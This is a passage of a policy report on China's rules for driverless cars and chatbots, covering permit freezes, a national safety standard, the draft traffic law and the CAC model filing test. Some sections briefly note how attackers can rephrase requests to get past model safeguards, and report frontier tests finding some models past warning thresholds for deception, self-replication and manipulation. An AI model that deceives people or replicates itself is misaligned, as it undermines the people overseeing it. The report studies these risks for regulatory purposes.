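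The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could still test with a person at the wheel, and Waymo's permits were unaffected. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits in California by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | What stopped | Reasons made public | Return |
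|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California, October 2023 | One company's driverless cars in one state | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | None before the owner ended funding in December 2024 |
| Protests in Wuhan, late 2024 | New approvals | None; press reports point to public anger | Early 2025 |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, December 2025 | One company's service in one city | A crash with a pedestrian | No date given |
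| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | One company's service in Wuhan, and new Level 4 permits nationwide | "System failure"; none for the permit freeze | Permits from July; some rides in Wuhan from August |

In the two Chinese cases that led to a wider freeze, the trouble was large and visible, but few or no people were hurt. The crash that put a person under a car led only to a local suspension. Officials seem to weigh public order at least as heavily as injury, which also fits Shanghai's use of "social impact" as a trigger. But three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the central government may have reacted to Wuhan mainly because a fault in one system can disable a hundred cars. A company trying to predict the next freeze would still do well to watch traffic jams and online anger as closely as crash statistics.

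### Whether a nationwide freeze was a good response

A freeze is a sensible response when nobody knows the cause of a failure. In April 2026 officials could not rule out that other companies' cars would also stop if they lost contact with their servers, and every additional car would have made such an event larger. The central government needed no new law to act, and it convened a meeting of city officials within two weeks. Gioino notes that the United States has no federal law on the safety of self-driving vehicles. Nothing comparable followed Waymo's blockage in San Francisco, although Waymo did change its software.

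But the freeze applied to new permits and left existing fleets on the road. By 2026 Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than a thousand cars, some of them abroad. If rival companies' cars shared Apollo Go's weakness, passengers in Beijing or Guangzhou were no safer on 30 April than on 30 March. Only the inspections could reduce that risk, and the ministries did not publish what they covered or found.

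The burden also fell on companies that had done nothing wrong. On the day of the report, shares in Pony.ai and WeRide fell by about 2 per cent, and Baidu's by up to 3.9 per cent, in Hong Kong. Huxiu, citing Caixin, reports that several companies expanded more slowly afterwards. A newcomer such as Momenta stood to lose the most because it could not start operating, while established companies could keep earning from the cars they already had. Baidu itself could still carry passengers in Shenzhen.

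Shared punishment may make the industry police itself. If one company's outage halts everyone's growth, its rivals have a reason to exchange information about faults and press for common standards. But shared punishment also reduces what each company gains from being careful, because a firm that spends heavily on backup systems gets the same freeze as one that does not. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether companies can see one another's faults. The cause of the Wuhan outage was still unpublished, so other companies had little to learn from it.

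Secrecy did more damage here than the breadth of the freeze. No one officially told companies that a freeze existed, what would end it or whether a good safety record could exempt them. In July, the public could not tell whether permits had returned because the cars now performed better or because the pressure had eased. California's suspension was narrower and lasted longer, but Cruise knew the charges against it and the steps it had to take.

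The ministries could have imposed a freeze just as fast and broad and still given companies a way out of it. Laboratories already test minimal-risk manoeuvres and data links on closed ground. Officials could have announced that they would cut the data link to a sample of each company's cars without warning, and that any company whose cars moved out of the lane could apply for permits again. The test would have taken days, so a company that had built its cars properly would have lost little time.

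## Turning city pilots into national rules

When the ministries halted new permits in the spring of 2026, China had no binding national standard for how safely a self-driving system must drive. It issued one in July, and a month later a draft traffic law with nine articles on self-driving vehicles reached the national legislature. Both follow years of local trials, in which a city lets a particular company run specific cars on specific roads. The national rules instead deal mainly with the car model and its maker, and leave most of the daily running of a robotaxi service to the cities.

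### The first approved Level 3 models

In November 2023, MIIT and three other ministries announced a national pilot that was an early step from test permits towards ordinary approval. It was open to Level 3 and Level 4 models ready for mass production. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explained in a commentary on the notice that a carmaker had to apply together with the organisation that would use the cars, and that a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat. The ministries admitted nine such consortia in June 2024, according to Wei Chao's *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars* (2024).

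No car won approval for another 18 months. In December 2025 MIIT cleared two electric saloons, the Deepal SL03 from Changan and the Arcfox Alpha S from BAIC, for use in Chongqing and Beijing. Both may drive themselves only in congested traffic on motorways and urban expressways, and may not change lanes. The Deepal may do so at up to 50 kilometres an hour and the Arcfox at up to 80, according to *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025).

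A BAIC official told Wu that the "L3 licences" companies previously held were only trial permits, and that the new approval was a shift from "approved for practice" to "approved for roads". The two do differ legally, but the official's description slightly overstates the change, since the approved cars also have to stay on designated roads.

| | City road-test permit | National access pilot |
|---|---|---|
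| **What officials approve** | A company's individual cars | A model, then its use on the road |
| **Who decides** | City departments | MIIT and three other ministries |
| **Who applies** | The company testing the system | A carmaker and the organisation that will use the cars |
| **State of the technology** | Still in development | Ready for mass production |
| **Where the cars may drive** | Roads the city has opened | A limited area of one city |
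| **Driver's seat** | Occupied at first, sometimes empty later | Occupied by a safety officer |

The last row helps explain why robotaxi companies kept using city permits. Wuhan had let Baidu charge for rides with no staff aboard since 2022, so a national pilot that required someone in the driver's seat offered the company little. The pilot also suits private buyers poorly, because the organisation using the cars must monitor them live, manage safety officers and take responsibility for crashes. Han Kun's lawyers concluded that this organisation would need to be able to run a whole service.

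Shenzhen's 2022 law provided for local model approval through a city catalogue of approved vehicles, more than a year before the national pilot. But the BAIC official said that no Level 3 car could be mass-produced, sold and used on public roads before December 2025, which suggests that Shenzhen's catalogue had not led to any such car.

### A binding standard for Levels 3 and 4

The pilot assessed each vehicle model individually. On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, which sets common safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and does not cover automated parking.

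*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes three layers of requirements. The maker must manage safety throughout the system's life, including after the cars are on the road. The system must meet requirements for how it switches on, drives, communicates with people and hands back control, and a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is fit to take over. Outside testers then check the maker's work and run their own tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that makers must tell users about the system's limits in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays.

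The maker also has to compile a safety file, which sets out what could go wrong, how the design deals with it and the evidence that the design works. For low sun, for example, a maker might explain that the radar can still detect a car when glare blinds the cameras, and attach the test results. An inspector who doubts the explanation can test that situation instead of picking one at random.

City applications included a test plan with a list of risks, but they covered only a limited trial by a few cars. No city seems to have required a file covering a system's whole life. The closer model is a United Nations regulation on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. MIIT says the national standard covers all of that regulation's core technical requirements and adds Chinese ones. The standard therefore draws on the cities' experience with outside laboratories, and probably at least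 as much on international negotiations. In November 2026 China and six other parties asked for a mandate to amend the UN text, with final proposals due by January 2029, so the Chinese standard may need revising soon after it takes effect.

The standard requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to prove. If attentive drivers had half the death rate of drivers as a whole, a fleet would have to drive about 880 million kilometres without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than an attentive driver. That is about four times the distance all of China's test vehicles had driven by mid-2026.

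Laboratories cannot use crash counts to confirm that a vehicle meets the benchmark. Inspectors have to judge it scene by scene, asking, for instance, whether an attentive driver would have slowed down for a child half hidden behind a bus. Their assessment depends heavily on the quality of the safety file, which the manufacturer writes.

### The draft traffic law

China enacted its Road Traffic Safety Law in 2003 and has since amended it only three times, each time in limited ways. The current revision went through public consultations in 2015 and 2021, according to *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) from NPC Observer, a website that follows the national legislature. The 2021 text had one provision on testing self-driving vehicles and eventually putting them on the market. By the first reading on 25 August 2026, this had grown into a chapter, Articles 95 to 103. The first of the draft's guiding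 ideas, according to the newspaper Legal Daily (2026), is to balance road safety with the growth of industries such as self-driving cars.

Article 95 gives state support to road tests, demonstration application and ordinary driving by automated vehicles. The first two came from the cities. The article defines an automated vehicle as one that does all the driving within its design operating conditions, so the definition covers both Level 3 and Level 4. The law treats a car as an ordinary vehicle if its automated function is off or if it has only driver assistance.

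Under Article 96 of the draft, a car model would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before it could get production approval or an import licence. The maker would also have to ensure that the self-driving system cannot switch on outside the conditions it was designed for. City applicants already take similar laboratory tests, but only to qualify for a trial, whereas the draft would require such a test before the car could be sold. A mandatory standard that would supply the test methods went out for comment in September 2026 and is due to take effect a year after publication.

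Article 97 holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the car is driving itself. A company that believes the offence was unrelated to the automated function has to prove it. Shenzhen's earlier law instead directs the police to the vehicle's owner or manager, as does the law of Jiaxing in Zhejiang.

The choice matters because several firms may be involved in making or running one car. BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S uses a driving system from Huawei. If the car ran a red light in automated mode, BAIC would have to answer to the police for Huawei's software and then settle the matter with Huawei. With a robotaxi, the fault may lie with the operator, for example if its remote officer sent the car the wrong way down a street. The draft's rule suits private cars better, since their owners cannot inspect or change the software. For robotaxis, there is a fair case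 for Shenzhen's and Jiaxing's rule.

If the draft passes unchanged, Jiaxing will have to amend its law, but Shenzhen may be able to keep its own rule under its special-zone powers.

The penalty is also unclear. The draft's general fine for drivers, owners and managers is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, which is too little to matter to a carmaker. Licence penalties wouldn't work either, because a company has no driving licence. Article 103 leaves it to the police ministry and other departments to decide how to handle these offences.

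Several other provisions resemble local rules but widen them:

- **Crash data.** Article 98 lets the police obtain a car's data after a crash and obliges the maker or importer to cooperate. Shanghai already collects such data, but only from cars in its own trials.
- **Insurance.** Article 99 requires liability insurance and leaves the details to the State Council. Companies already need cover for each vehicle to get a trial permit.
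- **Suspension.** Article 101 lets the authorities suspend or ban an automated system that poses a safety risk, and order a recall or repair. Shanghai's joint working group can suspend a company's trial in one city, but the draft would let national authorities stop a system everywhere.

After the Wuhan outage, Article 101 would have given the ministries an explicit power over cars already on the road. But it does not define how serious a risk must be for them to use it, or what a maker must show before its system can return.

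Article 102 requires makers to train owners and bars them from exaggerating what the system can do in their advertising. None of the nine articles deals with remote safety officers, fleet sizes or fares. Shanghai's limit of three cars per officer and Pingshan's distance thresholds would therefore remain local. Small delivery and cleaning machines also have no national rules yet. Pingshan, Longgang and the city of Yantai have written their own, and Article 103 calls for the ministries to write national ones.

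The draft traffic law had not had its second review by the end of November 2026. The legislature's next session after August ran from 2 to 6 November, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the proposed agenda did not list the draft. NPC Observer expects the law to pass after three reviews. A draft law on Antarctic activities had its first review in December 2025 and was due for its third in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026). At that pace, the traffic law would reach its third review around July 2027, just as the safety standard takes effect.

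### Who pays after a crash

Article 97 covers traffic offences, not compensation for injured people. The Supreme People's Court dealt with compensation on 7 September 2026, in Article 11 of its opinion on AI disputes, but created no special rule for self-driving cars. *Understanding the Supreme Court's New Rules* (An Ranran, Yicai, 2026) quotes a commentary in which the court's staff tell judges to use the existing law on traffic accidents and defective products until a special law exists. Judges first decide how responsible each side in the crash was, and then who on each side must ultimately pay. If a defect caused the crash, the injured person can claim from the maker or seller.

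Shenzhen's liability rule follows a similar order. The court may have known of the rule, but it based its opinion on the Civil Code, which already applied nationwide.

The opinion is more specific about driver assistance. If a driver's mistake and a defect in the car together cause harm, the injured person can sue both the driver and the maker or seller. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or they pay equally if the shares are unclear. For example, if the harm comes to 900,000 yuan and the shares are unclear, the driver and the maker owe 450,000 yuan each. If the driver has no money or insurance, the injured person may receive only the maker's half.

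Automated driving has no matching rule. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that a self-driving car has no driver whose fault could combine with the defect, though a person inside might have some duty to supervise. He also thought the court had little practice to draw on, because hardly any self-driving cars were on the road outside tests and demonstrations. When it announced the opinion (2026), the court said it had left out questions that lacked consensus until it had more experience. The pilots may supply that experience slowly, because a robotaxi company can settle to avoid a public judgment.

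The court has been firmer about who is driving when only assistance is switched on. In a guiding case from February 2026, a drunk man had used a device to defeat the car's driver monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reported that drivers remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat. This ruling affects far more people than the robotaxi rules do, because about 70 per cent of passenger cars have Level 2 assistance this year, according to MIIT.

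Evidence is another difficulty. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, argued in National Business Daily (2026) that carmakers should bear more of the burden of proof because they hold the data. Article 97 of the draft gives them more of that burden for traffic offences, but not when an injured person sues over a defect. That person can ask the court to order the maker to hand over its records, and may then need an expert to interpret them.

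### Handover between system and driver

In *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (Sixth Tone, 2026), Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the draft's self-driving provisions, said the provisions do not fully settle compensation, product liability or criminal liability. He singled out the handover of control between a person and the system.

If a Level 3 car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour asks the person to take over within ten seconds, it covers about 220 metres in that time. If it runs a red light in the third second, the automated function is still on and the maker is responsible for the offence. If the person takes the wheel in the ninth second and the car runs the light in the tenth, the function is off and the draft treats the car as an ordinary one, although the driver has had only one second to deal with a situation that the system created.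 The chapter sets neither a minimum warning time nor any duties for the person in a Level 3 car.

Placing the burden of proof on carmakers does little if they can alter the evidence. Some driver-assistance systems already switch themselves off a second before a collision, according to National Business Daily. Zheng warned that carmakers could deactivate an automated system or tamper with it to escape liability, and called for clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how to protect it from alteration.

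Regulators could treat the automated function as still active for a few seconds after a person takes over, unless the maker shows that the person acted recklessly. Makers would then gain nothing by having the function switch off at the last second. They would also have a reason to prompt drivers to take over earlier, though prompts that came too often would soon annoy drivers.

Criminal law is just as unsettled. Wei argues that a maker can be criminally liable for a fatal crash if it breached its duty of care in designing the system, even if nobody can explain the algorithm's decision. He also argues that the user may normally trust the car to obey traffic rules. The draft's chapter on self-driving vehicles does not settle the issue.

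### Eight years of local permits

National officials adopted the cities' procedures fairly quickly. The city of Beijing issued its road-test rules in 2017, and the ministries had a national trial version by April 2018. Binding requirements for the vehicles took much longer. The first one specific to automated driving, the recorder standard, took effect in January 2026, about eight years after Beijing's rules. The safety standard takes effect in July 2027, at least nine and a half years after those rules.

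| Element | Earlier local version | National version |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests | Beijing, 2017 | Trial rules, April 2018; draft law, Article 95 |
| Demonstration application | At least nine places, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen, before the 2021 rules | Trial rules, September 2021; draft law, Article 95 |
| Approval of a model | Shenzhen's catalogue, 2022 law | Access pilot, November 2023; first two models, December 2025 |
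| Data recorder | Shenzhen's recommended standard, 2023 | Mandatory standard, in force January 2026 |
| Live safety data | Shanghai, 2021 measures | Exchange standard planned by MIIT |
| Safety file and attentive-driver benchmark | None apparent | GB 44721-2026, in force July 2027 |
| Answering for offences | Shenzhen and Jiaxing: owner or manager | Draft law, Article 97: maker or importer |
| Suspension | Shanghai: one company's local trial | Draft law, Article 101: a system nationwide |

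The link between local and national rules is clear in the first two rows, because the ministries revised their rules after asking localities to report on their tests. For the other rows, the evidence is mostly that the local version came first, which does not prove that the ministries copied it.

By August 2026 more than 57,000 kilometres of Chinese roads were open to trials, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026), but because of the long wait for national rules, no national minimum was in force for how well the cars had to drive. In a research report on the industry, Zhao, Cui and Liu (2026) say the obstacles to wider use include national rules that lag behind the technology and enforcement that differs between regions. The organisations that supported their work include a carmaker and the operators of Beijing's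 and Guangzhou's demonstration zones, which would all gain from uniform rules, but the cities' conflicting rules on offences support what the report says.

Waiting also had some merit, because a detailed standard written in 2018 would have described systems that companies have since replaced. Even the new standard may be out of date in places. In November 2026 a national standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles. They include methods for testing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions with few hand-written rules.

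The planned exchange of safety-event data could shorten the wait next time. Suppose ten cities each have 100 robotaxis with the same software, every car drives 200 kilometres a day, and a fault appears once every million kilometres. Officials in each city would see the fault about once every 50 days and might well take it for bad luck. A national platform would record it about every five days, and officials there could notice that it kept recurring.

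## How China now approves and tests AI models

China wrote national rules for chatbots without first testing the rules in cities. Seven central agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the approval procedure.

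A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot based on its own model must assess the model's safety and then wait for a filing number. The assessment is long and specific but deals mainly with forbidden content and training data. The risks of a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control appear mostly in guidance and voluntary commitments.

### Two filings and a registration

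A company that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot has to file once for the algorithm and once for the service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.

The algorithm filing is the older of the two. The CAC and three other agencies introduced it in the *Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* (2021), which took effect in March 2022 and cover software such as the kind that picks a user's next video. A second set of rules extended the filing requirement to AI-generated media in January 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun's *Overview of China's AI Regulations* (2026). Both sets of rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

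Guangzhou's official guide to filing lists four documents for this step: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The company can submit them after it launches the service, but must do so within ten working days.

The generative AI filing has to come first. The company carries out a security assessment and sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, usually with the user agreement, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national CAC, which publishes the name and number of each service that completes the filing.

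A travel company that builds a booking assistant on another company's filed model has fewer requirements to meet. It registers the product with the local CAC office and shows users the model's name and filing number.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | Which office | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm filing** | Providers of recommendation or generative services that could influence public opinion | National CAC | Within ten working days of launch |
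| **Generative AI filing** | Companies offering such a service with their own model | Provincial CAC office, then national CAC | Before launch |
| **Registration** | Companies whose products call a filed model | Local CAC office | Before launch |

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 products built on them, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026, and new registrations rose from fewer than 30 a month to 52.

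In September and October, the national CAC completed 133 filings, about three per working day. At that pace, the provincial offices presumably do most of the detailed checking. Three of the 133 services run on the phone itself. Yicai's *124 Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026) reported seven such services for the previous two months.

### A filing that works like a licence

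Chinese ministries are not allowed to create a new licence through their own rules, so the 2023 Measures, which are ministry rules, require a filing instead. In principle, a filing only informs the authorities. In practice, a company waits for a filing number before it launches, so the generative AI filing works much like a licence.

Someone whose licence application fails is entitled to written reasons and can challenge the refusal in court, but a company whose file stays in the provincial office for months has a much weaker position. Liu Tianlong's *The Filing Duty of Algorithmic Recommendation Providers* (2025) describes disputes over the legal nature of even the older algorithm filing, and criticism that the limits on what companies must submit are unclear.

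Filing has become faster, at least in Beijing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that the city's officials give companies one-to-one guidance and say this has cut the average time to two months. Beijing had about 30 per cent of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

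Officials can also inspect a service after it launches and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

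### What the chatbot has to pass

The details of the assessment come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is not binding, but officials use it to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would be unlikely to get a filing or registration number. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Safety Assessment* that the standard's 2024 forerunner was not compulsory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, companies and outside testers used it. Some of the companies subject to the assessment helped draft the 2025 standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

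The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation. The last two are seriously wrong answers and useless ones in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

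| Part of the test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers on all 31 risks** | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the risks |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| **Questions the model should answer** | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
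| **Training data, checked by people** | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| **Training data, checked by software** | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The test in the third row stops companies from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, and the chatbot must answer nearly all the questions.

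The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. The questions target the 31 risks directly, so they should provoke far more failures than ordinary conversation does. The company must also screen what users type, keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week, and refresh its question banks every month. A model on a phone needs its own safety module, with a keyword library that updates whenever the phone is online.

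The test measures the average safety of a model's answers fairly precisely. A model that gives unsafe answers 12 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark on 1,000 random questions. The test is much worse at finding a weakness in one area. The bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism, so a random half of a 2,000-question bank would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent if its other answers were safe. On the refusal test, 20 of the 500 questions might concern terrorism, and about 12 of those would be among the 300 drawn. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would also pass, with a refusal rate of 96 per cent.

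A reviewer who looked at the failures would probably notice the cluster and might delay the filing. A separate pass mark for each risk would guarantee the delay, but the standard would then need more questions on the rarer risks.

Companies must also check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and reassess safety after an important update. They do this reassessment in-house, whereas a robotaxi company in Shanghai needs official approval for a material change. The standard's list of definitions doesn't include an "important" update. The editors who translated the standard at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter parts are easy to enforce, because Chinese companies are competing and releasing models so quickly.

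### Dangerous abilities and private use

None of the 31 risks specifically covers designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or evading human control, though some requests for help with an attack would fall under terrorism or national security. Even then, the test measures whether an answer is acceptable, so a model that refuses to write malware passes even if it could write it when the request is worded differently.

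A thousand questions are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, the test has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, by the same formula that applies to the cars' test distances. Unlike a driver, who meets a rare fault only by chance, an attacker can look for one by rephrasing a question thousands of times until the model provides the dangerous help. To estimate that risk, testers have to try to break the model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can do once they succeed.

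AI agents raise a further difficulty because they also act, for example by running code or sending messages. An agent could delete a company's records without ever producing a forbidden sentence. Beijing's July 2026 measures on agents mainly promote them. The measures cover technology, applications, industry and "ecosystem", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

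The 2023 Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model, give it to its own researchers and run thousands of copies internally without making the generative AI filing. The exemption makes sense for a regulator concerned with what the public reads, but it is harder to defend if the model could do harm before its release, for instance by attacking other computers during a test.

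Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, under measures that Morrison Foerster lists among China's AI rules. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on services that imitate a human personality. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported that the measures require safety management from deployment to the end of the service. One of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 was of this kind.

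Under CAC measures of September 2025, companies that provide services over Chinese networks must also report cybersecurity incidents (Bird & Bird, *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection Monthly Update*, 2025). A serious enough break-in at an AI company's servers would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear whether the company would have to report that its newest model had learned to hack into computer systems.

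### Frontier risks in law and guidance

China's legislature first added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment passed on 28 October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2025), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, says the amendment aims to promote both the safety and the development of AI. The new article commits the state to support research, data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis in national law for future rules but does not create a test or permit for powerful models.

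The national *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers extreme risks in much more depth. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both versions discuss the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about weapons and the possible loss of human control over AI systems. The second version makes preventing that loss of control one of its principles and suggests grading risks by a system's capability, purpose and scale of use. The framework is guidance, so a company can file a chatbot without showing that it has followed it.

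In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found the commitments similar to those Western companies had signed. However, the Chinese commitments do not set a capability level at which a company must stop, and no regulator enforces them.

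In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the most developed Chinese attempt to set risk thresholds for AI models. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed further or deployed until the risk is under control.

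The laboratory then tested models from several companies in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models had crossed it for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it.

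These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they show that a Chinese institute can run such tests and that its results were serious enough to call for extra safeguards under its own framework. The CAC's standard has no equivalent step. The *Research Report on AI Safety Governance* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, accepts that AI has made safety testing harder and that traditional management fits it poorly.

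### The missing national AI law

A national law could turn some of this guidance into duties, but progress has been slow. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reported that Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's standing committee, promised more research on AI-related legislation for 2026. Research comes before drafting, so legislation for chatbots is well behind legislation for self-driving cars, which already have a chapter in the draft traffic law.

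In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that would require a permit from a national AI office to develop or provide any AI product on a "negative list". Other products would need only a filing. Unlike the 2023 Measures, the proposal would cover development as well as public release. It has no official status, and its effect would depend almost entirely on which products were on the list.

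### Local AI laws, pilot zones and sandboxes

Cities have discretion under these national rules, but so far they have used it mostly to help the industry. Shanghai and Shenzhen both passed laws to promote AI in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

Shanghai's law lets city departments draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Officials instead talk to the company and guide it back into compliance. China's Administrative Penalty Law already excuses minor violations that are corrected in time and do no harm, so the list mainly tells companies in advance which violations officials will treat this way. Shanghai also divides products by risk. High-risk products go on a list and need a compliance review. For other products, the company discloses information beforehand and officials step in afterwards if necessary.

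Shenzhen's law lets a company test or pilot a low-risk product before a national or local standard exists, provided the product meets advanced international standards. This could help the maker of a new warehouse robot, but it does little for a chatbot maker, who is already subject to a national standard and a national filing requirement.

China also has national AI pilot zones. The Ministry of Science and Technology had approved 18 by the end of 2021, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan. It asked them to demonstrate uses of AI, build infrastructure, study social effects and try out policies. These zones differ from those for self-driving cars because approval as a zone does not exempt local companies from the CAC's filing requirements or let the city license a model.

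Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area, where the city also began its self-driving zone, opened a data-training base with a regulatory sandbox in 2024. The regulatory relief appears to cover the use of training data, which companies worry could lead to copyright and privacy claims. A model trained at the base still needs a filing before the public can use it.

The CAC's December 2025 draft of the measures on human-like AI proposed a different kind of sandbox. The CAC would promote a national sandbox platform and encourage providers of human-like AI services to run safety tests on it. Officials might also see the results, but unlike a typical regulatory sandbox, the platform would not relax any rules.

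| Instrument | What it relaxes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Shanghai AI law, 2022** | Penalties for listed minor violations | The rules themselves, and CAC filing |
| **Shenzhen AI law, 2022** | The wait for a standard, for low-risk products | CAC filing for public generative AI |
| **National AI pilot zones** | No CAC requirement | CAC filing |
| **Beijing data-training base, 2024** | Apparently some constraints on using data | CAC filing before public release |
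| **Sandbox platform in the 2025 CAC draft** | Nothing | The measures on human-like AI, and CAC filing |

### Licences for exporting AI

The closest thing China has to a licence for advanced AI comes from trade policy. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

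The export controls would apply to particular technologies regardless of what a model's answers contain, and officials could refuse permission before a transfer. Both features make the controls more like a licensing system for powerful AI than the CAC's filing is. But they are meant to control who outside China obtains the technology, so a company could use a listed model within China without an export licence.

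The draft also has large gaps. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to let the same customer use the model through a website or app.

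## Whether competition between cities weakens safety standards

Chinese cities compete for both self-driving and AI companies. This competition could lead to a race to the bottom, in which cities lower their safety standards in turn to attract business from one another. The vehicle pilots are the best place to look for this effect, because cities set many of the safety rules for self-driving cars but hardly any for chatbots.

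Such a race depends on five conditions:

1. City officials gain from economic growth.
2. Companies can choose between cities.
3. Looser rules attract companies.
4. Part of the harm falls on other places, or comes after the officials have moved on.
5. The central government does not correct the problem in time.

### How the race would work

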